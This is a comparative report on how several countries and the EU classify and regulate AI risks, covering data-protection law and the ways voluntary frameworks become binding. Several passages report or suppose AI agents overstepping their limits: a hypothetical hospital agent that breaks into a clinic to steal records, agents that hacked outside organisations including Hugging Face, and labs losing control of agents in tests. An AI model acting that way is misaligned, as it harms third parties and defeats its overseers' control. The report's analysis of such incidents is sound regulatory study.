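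Japan's list can cover a broad range of harms because it is voluntary, so no official has to prove in court that one of them has occurred. This breadth makes the list useful for planning, but the list is a poor basis for enforcement. If a hiring tool favours men, a rejected applicant would have to rely on employment law or a claim for damages.

Japan's active cyber defence legislation is far more forceful. Parliament passed it in May 2025, and it takes effect in stages until 2027. Operators of critical infrastructure must tell the government about important computer systems and report intrusions. The government can analyse some communications data, such as IP addresses, to detect attacks. Police and the armed forces can also enter and disable a server being used for a serious attack, normally with an independent commission's approval.

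These powers depend on what is under attack and how serious the threat is. The law has no separate category for AI, so the police wouldn't need to establish whether a person or an AI agent chose each step before disabling the server. That helps in an emergency, when tracing responsibility could take weeks. The law doesn't cover harms that involve no attack, such as a medical chatbot inventing a dose, which are still left to the voluntary guidelines.

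When the cyber law passed, its fifteen critical infrastructure sectors included electricity, railways and finance but not healthcare, which the government was considering adding. A hospital's AI could therefore be used in one of the most sensitive settings in the business guidelines and still fall outside the cyber law's reporting duties.

### Singapore grades agents by what they can do

Singapore has no general AI law. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority, which both promotes and regulates the digital economy, publishes voluntary frameworks and updates them as the technology changes. The framework for generative AI, written with the AI Verify Foundation and published in May 2024, covers nine areas, including data, testing, security, incident reporting and labelling the origin of content. These areas are mostly tasks for companies and governments rather than categories of harm.

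The framework for agentic AI, launched in January 2026, is closer to a taxonomy. It identifies five kinds of harmful result: an agent can act wrongly, act without authorisation, treat people unfairly, leak data or disrupt the systems connected to it. Companies using the framework then assess an agent by features that affect how likely it is to cause harm and how much harm it could do.

The hospitals' booking agent shows how these features change the assessment:

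| Feature | Lower risk | Higher risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to data | It sees only free appointment times | It can open medical records |
| Actions | It can read the calendar | It can change the calendar |
| Reversibility | Staff can restore the old appointment before anyone notices | A patient has already cancelled a journey to hospital |
| Autonomy | It follows a fixed procedure | It plans its own steps |
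| Outside systems | It works only on the hospital's network | It reads websites and emails from strangers |

This is more useful to an engineer than a label such as "healthcare AI", because most of these features can be changed. The hospital could give the agent read-only access, or make it ask for approval before moving an urgent appointment. The framework recommends limiting an agent's tools and permissions in advance and choosing when a person must approve an action. It also warns that people may get into the habit of approving everything an agent proposes, so adding approvals doesn't always make the agent safer.

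The framework doesn't convert these features into a score, so two hospitals could weigh them differently. An agent that can read highly sensitive records but not change them is hard to compare with one that can cancel operations but not see who the patients are. A regulator would eventually need a rule for such cases if the framework became binding.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published separate guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024. Much like the British code, they begin with a risk assessment and recommend measures for five stages, from planning to disposal. They cover ordinary attacks, such as those on the supply chain, and attacks specific to AI, such as poisoning. They explicitly exclude fairness, AI safety in the wider sense, and criminals' use of AI for malware or scams. In October 2025, the agency began consulting on additional guidance for AI agents.

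These exclusions make the guidelines unusually clear about the difference between safety and security. The guidelines apply if an outsider makes the booking agent reveal records, but the hospital needs other guidance if biased data leads the agent to give some groups of patients later appointments. An agent that breaks into another clinic's systems to finish its task is harder to classify, because it is a security threat to the clinic but a safety failure for the hospital that runs the agent.

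Singapore's binding law is the Cybersecurity Act of 2018, which imposes duties on those responsible for critical information infrastructure in eleven sectors, including healthcare. The Act classifies computer systems by their importance to the country and has no separate class for AI. A hospital's AI assistant would be covered if it formed part of a designated system. Amendments passed in 2024 extended the Act to essential services that rely on systems owned by someone else, which matters for hospitals because they are more likely to rent an AI system than to build one.

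### India's risk list and the laws behind it

India's electronics and IT ministry released the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. They have no binding force, and they conclude that India doesn't need a separate AI law at present because existing laws can deal with many of the risks. They sort those risks into six groups:

- **Malicious uses:** for example, someone makes a deepfake or poisons a model's data.
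- **Bias and discrimination:** a person loses a job opportunity because a system relied on inaccurate data.
- **Transparency failures:** a company trains AI on personal data without telling people.
- **Systemic risks:** market concentration or geopolitical instability disrupts the supply of AI.
- **Loss of control:** an AI system acts in ways that people can't correct, and threatens public order or safety.
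- **National security:** for example, an adversary uses AI to attack critical infrastructure or spread disinformation.

These groups mix causes, effects and victims, so one event can easily belong to several. If a hostile government poisoned the model controlling an electricity network, the attack would be both malicious use and a threat to national security. Such overlap is tolerable in a planning document, but a law that used the groups to set companies' duties would need rules for it.

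India uses "systemic risk" to mean losing access to AI or depending too heavily on a few suppliers, whereas EU law uses the term for large-scale harm from a highly capable model. The Indian category is closer to the entry in China's framework on cuts to the supply of chips and software, and reflects India's heavy use of foreign AI.

India's guidelines recommend a risk assessment framework specific to the country, based on evidence of actual harm, and a national database of AI incidents. Evidence from India would help because a list of risks from Europe or the United States might miss problems such as a model's poor performance in Indian languages or its effects on caste discrimination. But if the framework relies on evidence of actual harm, loss of control of AI systems could be ranked low simply because there are few cases to count.

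India's binding rules on AI come largely from the Information Technology Act of 2000, along with criminal, consumer and data-protection law. The IT Act penalises unauthorised access and damage to computer systems, gives special protection to critical infrastructure, and provides the legal basis for the national cyber emergency team's incident-reporting rules. It covers an AI system as a computer resource, regardless of which risk group the guidelines place it in.

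The older law fits some AI companies poorly. It has rules for "intermediaries", such as social networks and hosting services, that carry other people's content. A chatbot composes its own answers, so it is unclear whether its provider is an intermediary and can claim an intermediary's protection from liability. The guidelines recommend clarifying how the Act classifies the different companies involved in AI.

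In February 2026, the government amended its rules under the IT Act to require labels on realistic AI-generated content and to give platforms three hours, instead of 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order. India could act quickly on deepfakes because it didn't need a new statute. Bias in the CV tool would be harder to address this way, because the rules are designed for online content, and a platform can't label or take down a private ranking of applicants.

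### The five compared

| Country | Basis of classification | Binding force | Cybersecurity link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | Research areas for the gravest risks; otherwise, the law that applies to each use | No statutory AI classes; the 2025 security code is voluntary | Existing rules protect essential services; the cyber bill, still before Parliament in late November 2026, would add data centres and powers on AI incidents |
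| South Korea | Use and potential harm; generated content; training compute with further conditions | Binding since January 2026, with small fines and a grace period | The Network Act covers intrusions; the AI Basic Act requires incident monitoring for high-performance AI |
| Japan | Technical or social origin of the risk, and the company's role | The AI Promotion Act has no fines; the business guidelines are voluntary | The active cyber defence law protects critical infrastructure and has no AI class |
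| Singapore | An agent's access, actions, reversibility and autonomy | Voluntary | Separate guidelines on securing AI are voluntary; the Cybersecurity Act binds those responsible for critical systems |
| India | Six groups that mix causes, effects and victims | Voluntary, though the 2026 rules on AI-generated content are binding | The IT Act covers unauthorised access and critical infrastructure, whatever the AI risk group |

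## Which AI risks does data-protection law cover?

Data-protection law covers an AI risk only if it involves information about an identifiable person. When it does, the law applies whatever the model's size or the AI system's risk class. In the EU, the GDPR mainly binds the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the information. For the hospital chatbot, that is usually the hospital.

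Four risks that appear in national AI lists fall at least partly under the GDPR:

| Risk | Main duty | Who is protected | What that person can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlawful collection of training data | Have a legal ground and tell people about the use | Anyone in the data, including people who never used the product | Object, or ask for erasure |
| Personal data recoverable from a trained model | Keep the data secure | Anyone whose data the model has absorbed | Ask for access or erasure |
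| False statements about real people | Take every reasonable step to keep data accurate | The person the statement describes | Ask for correction or erasure |
| Significant automated decisions | Don't leave the decision entirely to software, with some exceptions | The person the decision affects | Demand human review and an explanation, and contest the result |

In all four cases, people can also complain to a regulator, or sue for compensation if they suffered harm. For most of these breaches, the regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

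### Collecting the training data

A developer can't realistically ask everyone who appears on billions of web pages for consent. Most therefore rely on another legal ground, "legitimate interest", which allows a company to use personal data for its own purposes if people's rights don't outweigh them. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the board that brings together Europe's data-protection regulators, sets out a test with three steps. A developer that wants to train a medical chatbot on posts from a patients' forum could apply it as follows:

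1. **Is the interest legitimate?** It must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Building a chatbot to help users qualifies.
2. **Is the data necessary?** If the chatbot would work as well with names and locations removed, the developer should remove them.
3. **Do the patients' interests outweigh the developer's?** Much depends on what they could reasonably expect. Someone who posted in a closed support group probably didn't expect to train a commercial product.

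The GDPR gives health data special protection, so legitimate interest alone isn't enough to justify using the forum's data. The developer also needs an exception, such as the patients' explicit consent or proof that they clearly made the information public themselves.

AI agents make the collection of personal data harder to control, since a person who connects an agent to their email also exposes the data of everyone who writes to them. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, reports that several global technology companies had planned to train models on private messages reached in this way. The Commission told them that such training breaches the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. It secured this commitment without a fine or a court case, but the result depends on the companies keeping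 their word.

Formal enforcement has been less successful. In December 2024, Italy's regulator announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal ground. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called it the first generative AI fine under the GDPR. A Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), the court found that Italy had lost jurisdiction in February 2024, when Ireland became OpenAI's lead regulator, so the court never examined whether the training was lawful.

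Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts one fine, which no longer stands. That count omits the €5 million fine Italy imposed in 2025 on the maker of the companion chatbot Replika. The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on the basic question of when training on public web pages is lawful.

### When a model contains personal data

According to the EDPB, the GDPR can still apply to a model after training ends. Although a trained model stores numbers rather than documents, personal data can remain "absorbed" in its parameters, and people can sometimes extract it by attacking the model or simply by asking it questions.

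Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the data:

- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain it through queries, whether deliberately or by accident.

When deciding whether an AI model is anonymous, regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from it. The same model could therefore count as anonymous when only a company's employees can access it, but not after the company publishes the weights. Models designed to reproduce personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, do not count as anonymous.

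"Insignificant" has no numerical threshold, and research on extraction moves quickly, so a developer can't be sure that a model that passes today will still pass in two years. Filtering the chatbot's answers may not help much either, because the assessment should also consider direct access to the underlying model. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) also distinguish the model from the system around it.

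The GDPR's security duty covers a model that isn't anonymous, so the company must protect it in proportion to the risk. Anyone who steals the weights of such a model also takes personal data. Only the AI Act and cybersecurity law govern how an anonymous model's weights are protected.

The EDPB also considered AI models that were trained unlawfully. If the developer is also the one using the model, and the model still contains personal data, regulators decide case by case whether that use is unlawful too. If a hospital rents such a model, it should first check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found that the training broke the law. The check should be more thorough if the hospital's use is riskier.

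If a developer trains a model unlawfully and then makes it truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running the model, as long as its operation involves no personal data. Regulators can still punish the original collection and, under the opinion, can order the deletion of a model in serious cases, but an anonymous model can otherwise stay in use.

Individuals have less power over finished models than the table suggests. In one complaint that the Data Protection Commission (2026) settled, a person objected to an AI company's use of their data. The company reported that it had not found the person's email address in its training data, and promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs. Such a filter does not change existing models. Reliably removing one person's data from those models could require retraining them, which few regulators would order for a single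 complaint.

### A false murder conviction

The GDPR's accuracy principle, Article 5(1)(d), predates chatbots that generate false information. Its best-known test involves Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian. ChatGPT falsely stated that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years. The output mixed these claims with his full name and some details that resembled his real life.

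The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's regulator on 20 March 2025, asking it to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model. Holmen said in noyb's *AI hallucinations* that he was most scared that someone might read the output and believe it. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT it had since improved by adding online search.

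Norway passed the case to Ireland, which was the lead regulator by June 2025. In late November 2026, 20 months after filing, noyb still listed the case as pending.

Correcting false personal data in a model is difficult as well as slow. In an earlier complaint, noyb asked OpenAI to correct a public figure's date of birth, and the company replied that it couldn't. A model doesn't store each fact as a separate entry that can be edited, as a hospital can edit a line in a patient's file. Giving the model access to search may make a false answer less likely, but it doesn't remove whatever produced that answer.

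OpenAI could also argue that the invented murders aren't personal data. Meyerdierks and Jansen argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the output appears fictional or factual. The GDPR would then cover a believable criminal record but not a story in which Holmen fights a dragon. This limit seems sensible, and the EDPB's opinion lends it some support by accepting that personal data obtained from a model can be inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically.

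### Decisions by software

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law permits it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can insist on human review, give their side and contest the decision.

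The employer in the CV example could try to get around the word "solely" by having a recruiter click "approve" on every rejection, but the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, on a German credit-scoring agency. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a CV ranking could itself count as the automated decision for every applicant whom the recruiter never looks at. In 2025, the court added that a company must explain in understandable terms how it used the person's data, and that handing over a formula isn't enough.

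When an employer uses an AI tool in hiring, the AI Act's duties on the tool's maker apply mostly before the tool is sold. The GDPR also gives a rejected applicant a right they can exercise against the employer after the decision.

### High risk under one law only

The GDPR has a separate test for high risk. An organisation must carry out an impact assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's "rights and freedoms", in the words of the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). Large-scale use of health data always requires an assessment, as does extensive automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions about people. If the risk stays high despite safeguards, the organisation must consult the regulator before starting.

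The AI Act lists uses of AI, while a GDPR assessment examines what one organisation plans to do with particular people's data. The same software can therefore need an assessment in one workplace but not in another.

| System | High-risk under the AI Act? | High risk under the GDPR? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Booking assistant for forty hospitals | Probably not | Yes, because it uses health data on a large scale |
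| AI that balances load on a power grid | Yes, as a safety component | No, if it uses no personal data |
| CV-ranking tool | Yes | Yes, if employers rely heavily on its rankings |

For the booking assistant, the impact assessment may be the only document in which EU law requires the hospitals to record the risk of a fatal delay. The risk could still get little attention there, because the people who carry out these assessments tend to look for data leaks and excessive data collection.

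### Which GDPR changes have passed?

None of the GDPR changes in the Digital Omnibus had become law by early December 2026. The European Commission proposed them separately from the amendments to the AI Act, which are already in force. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position. Talks can't start until the European Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

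In one of the two Digital Omnibus proposals that matter most for AI, the Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. Information would no longer necessarily count as personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. This could have undermined the EDPB's test for AI models, which considers what anyone might extract from them. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected the change and kept the existing definition.

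The member states did accept a new article on AI, 88bis, which would state expressly that companies can develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that developers often rely on this ground already and that the article would settle a legal dispute. noyb calls the article "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail. It also argues that the safeguards the member states added only repeat existing duties.

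The disagreement is about the balancing step, in which a developer must weigh its interests against those of the patients on the forum. The change is modest if the final text keeps this step. If the text instead presumes that the developer's interests prevail, the patients lose their best protection and would have to find out about the training and object to it themselves.

### China's two entries

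The *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) resembles the GDPR in structure, but it does not include legitimate interest as a general legal basis for processing personal data. A company therefore usually needs consent to train a model on personal data, though it can use, within a reasonable scope, information that people have already made public unless they refuse. As written, Chinese law is stricter than European law about training data, and Article 88bis would widen the gap.

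One of the two entries on personal data in TC260's framework covers both improper collection and leaks from a trained model. It describes sensitive information as hidden in the model's parameters because nobody made the model "forget" it. This is close to the EDPB's view that a model can absorb personal data, but the entry doesn't specify when a model itself counts as personal information.

The other entry covers false statements about people, where a model fails to ensure the quality of personal information and its inaccurate or incomplete output harms someone's rights. The wording closely follows Article 8 of the law, as translated in Prighter's *Chapter I (Art. 1 - 12)*. The framework is voluntary, but the duty in Article 8 is binding. Someone in Holmen's position could ask the company to correct or delete the information and sue if it refused.

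The law also requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and companies can't use them to charge some customers unreasonably different prices, according to Prighter's *Chapter II (Art. 13 - 37)*. If a decision significantly affects someone, they can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by software alone. Besides imposing fines, regulators can suspend a company's business or revoke its licences, as the PCPD, Hong Kong's privacy regulator, notes.

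### The United States, South Korea and India

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so protection depends on the sector and the state. Federal health privacy law covers the records a hospital gives its chatbot, but generally not the symptoms a person types into a chatbot at home. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive people about their data. In 2021, it made the photo-app company Everalbum delete facial-recognition models built from users' pictures, a tougher remedy than OpenAI faced in Italy.

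California's privacy law comes closest to the GDPR. Since 2025, it has stated that personal information can exist inside AI systems capable of outputting it, a simpler rule than the EDPB's test. However, the law largely excludes publicly available information, which includes much of what developers collect from the web. From January 2027, businesses that use software in place of human judgement for hiring, lending and similar decisions must tell people in advance, explain the result on request and often let them opt out.

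Americans mostly have to rely on defamation law to challenge false statements about them. In May 2025, a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. One reason was that the journalist who saw the output hadn't believed it. Under the GDPR's accuracy principle, it wouldn't matter whether anyone believed the story about Holmen.

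Since March 2024, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has allowed people to refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects them, or to ask for an explanation. If a CV-screening tool rejects an applicant without human involvement, the applicant can therefore ask the employer for an explanation. The AI Basic Act does not require one from an employer that only uses the tool.

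India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 relies mainly on consent, and its main duties are due to start in May 2027. It exempts data that people have made public themselves and provides no specific right against automated decisions.

### Risks outside data law

Most of the catastrophic risks in national lists have little to do with personal data. Personal data may play no part when a model helps someone make a nerve agent, when a robot injures a factory worker because glare blinded its camera, or when chip supplies are cut. Data-protection law also does almost nothing about job losses or energy use.

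Data-protection law covers false output only when it is about an identifiable person. Holmen has rights under the GDPR if a chatbot falsely accuses him of a crime. But if a chatbot makes up a lethal dose for a heart medicine, the false information is about a drug, so a patient who takes that dose has to rely on product-safety or liability law.

Data-protection law may or may not cover a loss of control, depending on whether personal data is involved. It applied when the hospital's agent broke into the neighbouring clinic and took patient records, and both organisations would have to answer for their security. If the agent had instead broken into a waterworks and changed the pipe pressure, data-protection regulators would probably have had no case, although more people could have been hurt.

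## How does a voluntary framework come to bind a company?

A voluntary framework binds a company once a law, a regulator or a customer attaches consequences to it. Companies don't have to sign the EU's Code of Practice or adopt NIST's framework, but they can lose something by declining, and more by joining and then failing to do what they committed to.

| Route | What the company does | What it gains | If it breaks its word |
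| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easier proof | Signs the EU's Code of Practice | A simpler way to show that it complies with the AI Act | It loses the easy proof, and risks a fine if it has also broken the Act |
| Legal defence | Follows NIST's framework | A possible defence in Texas | It loses the defence |
| Publish and follow | Publishes its own safety framework, as California requires | Freedom to write its own rules | The state can seek up to $1 million per violation |
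| Contract | Promises a customer that it will follow a framework | The sale | The customer can end the contract or sue |

China has a similar route, in which regulators use recommended standards as a yardstick for compliance with binding rules.

### Easier proof in the EU

The EU's Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter, which contains the four named risks, is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer that signs can therefore rely on it to show that it meets the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

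This is weaker than a presumption of conformity, which Recital 117 of the Act (reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX) reserves for European standards. Under the Code's terms (as copied on artificialintelligenceact.eu), adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission could still find that a developer who followed every measure had broken the Act, although that would be awkward after endorsing the Code.

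In practice, companies that sign the Code get lighter supervision, with the European Commission concentrating on whether they keep to it. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers that don't sign must report their own measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and show how those measures satisfy the Act. One suggested method is a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with the Code's, so a company that refuses to sign may still end up measuring itself against the Code. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models.

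The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and has to prove compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* reports that Meta refused to sign, arguing that the rules stifle innovation. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list. The Act still binds all of these companies if they offer general-purpose models in the EU.

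A signatory can withdraw from the Code at any time or decline to sign an updated version. Breaking the Code is not an offence in itself because, according to the European Commission, it creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act intentionally or negligently, or for failing to cooperate with an investigation, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount, but the article doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. Keeping the commitments would presumably reduce a fine, and breaking them might increase it.

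For the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that hadn't yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to demand documents, examine models, order corrective measures and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The Commission can also cut a company off from the EU market, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026).

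The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler infers from them that the office expects developers to have already signed the Code or met its three chapters another way. By October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

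Staffing may limit how far the Commission can check what companies tell it. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission's AI Office had 38 people on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. A Pour Demain study, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. With fewer people, the office has to rely more on developers' own documents about themselves.

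Lawyers have begun to read the Code much as they read legislation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the commitment to decide who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It interprets the wording by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, as is usual for a statute, and turns the result into a checklist. A developer that signed the Code as a statement of good intentions could therefore have made quite specific promises.

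### A legal defence in Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm, unlawfully discriminate against people, or cause certain other harms. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and a company gets 60 days to correct a violation before the state can sue. Penalties can reach $200,000 for a violation that can't be corrected.

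The Texas Act gives a company a defence if it discovers a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Suppose the maker of the CV tool finds that an employee deliberately set it to reject applicants over 50. The company could point to its review and to the tests, records and assigned responsibilities it had put in place under NIST's framework. If it had adopted the framework but not followed it in practice, it would probably lose the defence. It would not be penalised for neglecting NIST's advice, because Texas doesn't require anyone to follow it.

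The defence offers limited protection. A company whose hiring tool unintentionally discriminates against older applicants doesn't violate the Texas Act, which requires intent, so it wouldn't need the defence. It could still face a claim under employment law, where the Texas defence doesn't apply. It is also hard to judge whether a company "substantially complies", because NIST's documents don't set a threshold for compliance.

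Texas law refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile, so a federal edit can change what a company must do to use the state's defence. This keeps the defence up to date without a new vote in Texas. But if NIST dropped harmful bias from the profile for political reasons, a company could neglect bias and still claim to follow the latest version.

Cybersecurity and privacy laws used this method first. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Tennessee's privacy law has a similar defence for companies that follow NIST's Privacy Framework.

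### Publish and follow in California

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have a safety framework but lets them decide most of its content. A developer must publish how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow what it has published. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks.

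The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's law will impose a similar duty from January 2027, and Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier developers' safety frameworks, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that two outside teams will test every new model for cyber-attack abilities, then releases one that only one team has tested. Under SB 53, California would have to prove only that the developer broke its own rule, not that the model was dangerous. If the developer had promised "appropriate testing", the state would have a much weaker case. The law therefore gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove exact numbers and firm conditions from its framework, although these are the parts most useful to the public.

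In an early dispute, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September 2026 that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported this as a possible breach of SB 53. The outcome could depend on exactly what OpenAI promised in its framework and when.

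A company's public promises can also bind it through older laws against deceiving the public. In September, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The state argues that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

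Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, much less than SB 53's maximum penalty. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could matter far more. If the state wins, developers will have to be careful about safety claims in blog posts and interviews as well as in their formal frameworks. They might respond by making more accurate claims, or simply fewer of them.

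### Purchasing and contracts

A customer can turn a voluntary framework into an obligation by writing it into a contract. The hospital group could require its AI supplier to follow the British code on AI security, allow an annual audit and report any weakness that could expose patient records. If the supplier broke these terms, the group could withhold payment, end the contract or claim damages, depending on what the contract allows.

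American defence contracts are a well-developed example of how a voluntary framework becomes binding. Many require suppliers to apply a NIST catalogue of security controls and to report a score for how fully they have done so. One contractor, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110, but an outside consultant later put it at minus 142. In 2025, the company paid $4.6 million to settle allegations that it had wrongly taken public money while falling short of the requirements. NIST had no power to punish the company, but the contract made the catalogue binding, and the government could recover money under the False Claims Act.

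The EU's Code may come to play a similar role for models. Esther Mallowah of the accountancy body ICAEW suggests that a developer's adherence could give organisations some comfort about the models they use. A hospital, for example, can't inspect a frontier developer's laboratory, so a signed commitment that the AI Office monitors is more useful to it than the developer's marketing.

Contracts protect only the parties that sign them, and only if those parties have enough bargaining power. A defence ministry can insist on an audit, while a small clinic will usually have to accept the developer's standard terms. If a hospital's supplier breaks a security promise and patient records leak, the patients normally can't sue under the contract and must rely on data-protection law or a negligence claim.

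### Do companies keep purely voluntary promises?

The most detailed evidence concerns eight commitments that AI companies made to the White House, starting in July 2023. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights and help people recognise AI-generated content. No law penalised companies that broke these promises, and the White House set up no system to check whether they kept them.

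*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies on each, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company earns a point if its documents show that it has done what the indicator describes.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, although Apple had joined only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, took the top six places. Membership may have helped them adopt better practices, but they are also large AI developers with more to publish.

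The 16 companies did worst on the security of model weights, with an average score of 17 percent, which works out at 8 of a possible 48 points across all of them. The three indicators were cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on all three.

These scores measure public evidence, so a zero doesn't prove that a company left its weights unprotected. Companies have good reasons to keep some security details secret, and they hadn't promised to publish them. Some signatories also mostly don't develop their own models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that it is unclear whether the commitments changed what companies did. OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models just as much without them.

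Still, a company can reveal that it has an insider-threat programme without helping thieves. The low score means outsiders had little way to tell whether a company had kept this promise. The EU's Code and SB 53 have since put the largest developers' weight security under legal supervision, so a repeat of the study might find more evidence to score.

The promises themselves can also be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared 12 companies' policies with 65 criteria and gave them scores of only 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices already in those policies would have scored 52 percent. The study graded what companies wrote, not whether they did it, so a company could keep every promise in its framework and still score badly.

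The California lawsuit may produce better evidence, because investigators can demand documents that researchers can't. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had told the public about 27 cases in which it lost control of its agents in tests, but the complaint alleges that it admitted more than 80 to investigators. If a court confirms those figures, studies based on public documents may be giving companies too much credit.

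### Who should define the risks?

Supporters of voluntary frameworks argue that they adapt faster than statutes and let companies try different methods. The EU's experience lends this some support. Independent experts began drafting the Code in July 2024 and published it a year later, after feedback from more than 1,400 participants. Meanwhile, the standards for high-risk systems ran so late that legislators postponed the duties that depended on them.

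Frameworks can also draw on expertise that legislators rarely have. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that tests AI models, places a model at one level of cyber risk if it succeeds half of the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. At that level, the template requires the developer to protect the model's weights more strongly and check the identity of users who want its advanced hacking abilities. A threshold like this can go out of date within a year, which is a good reason to keep it out of a statute.

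Critics object that the company being judged also chooses the limit. Under the Code, a developer whose model was about to reach the eight-hour limit could propose sixteen hours instead. Companies can also influence the laws that enforce their promises. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry.

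Supporters' best reply is that developers no longer have complete freedom. Signatories to the Code can't ignore the four named risks and must justify their limits to the AI Office, while California makes developers publish their reasons for changing their frameworks. Regulators with a few dozen staff might also set worse limits than the companies would. If every developer knew a government test in advance, they could train their models to pass it even as the real danger shifted to something the test didn't measure.

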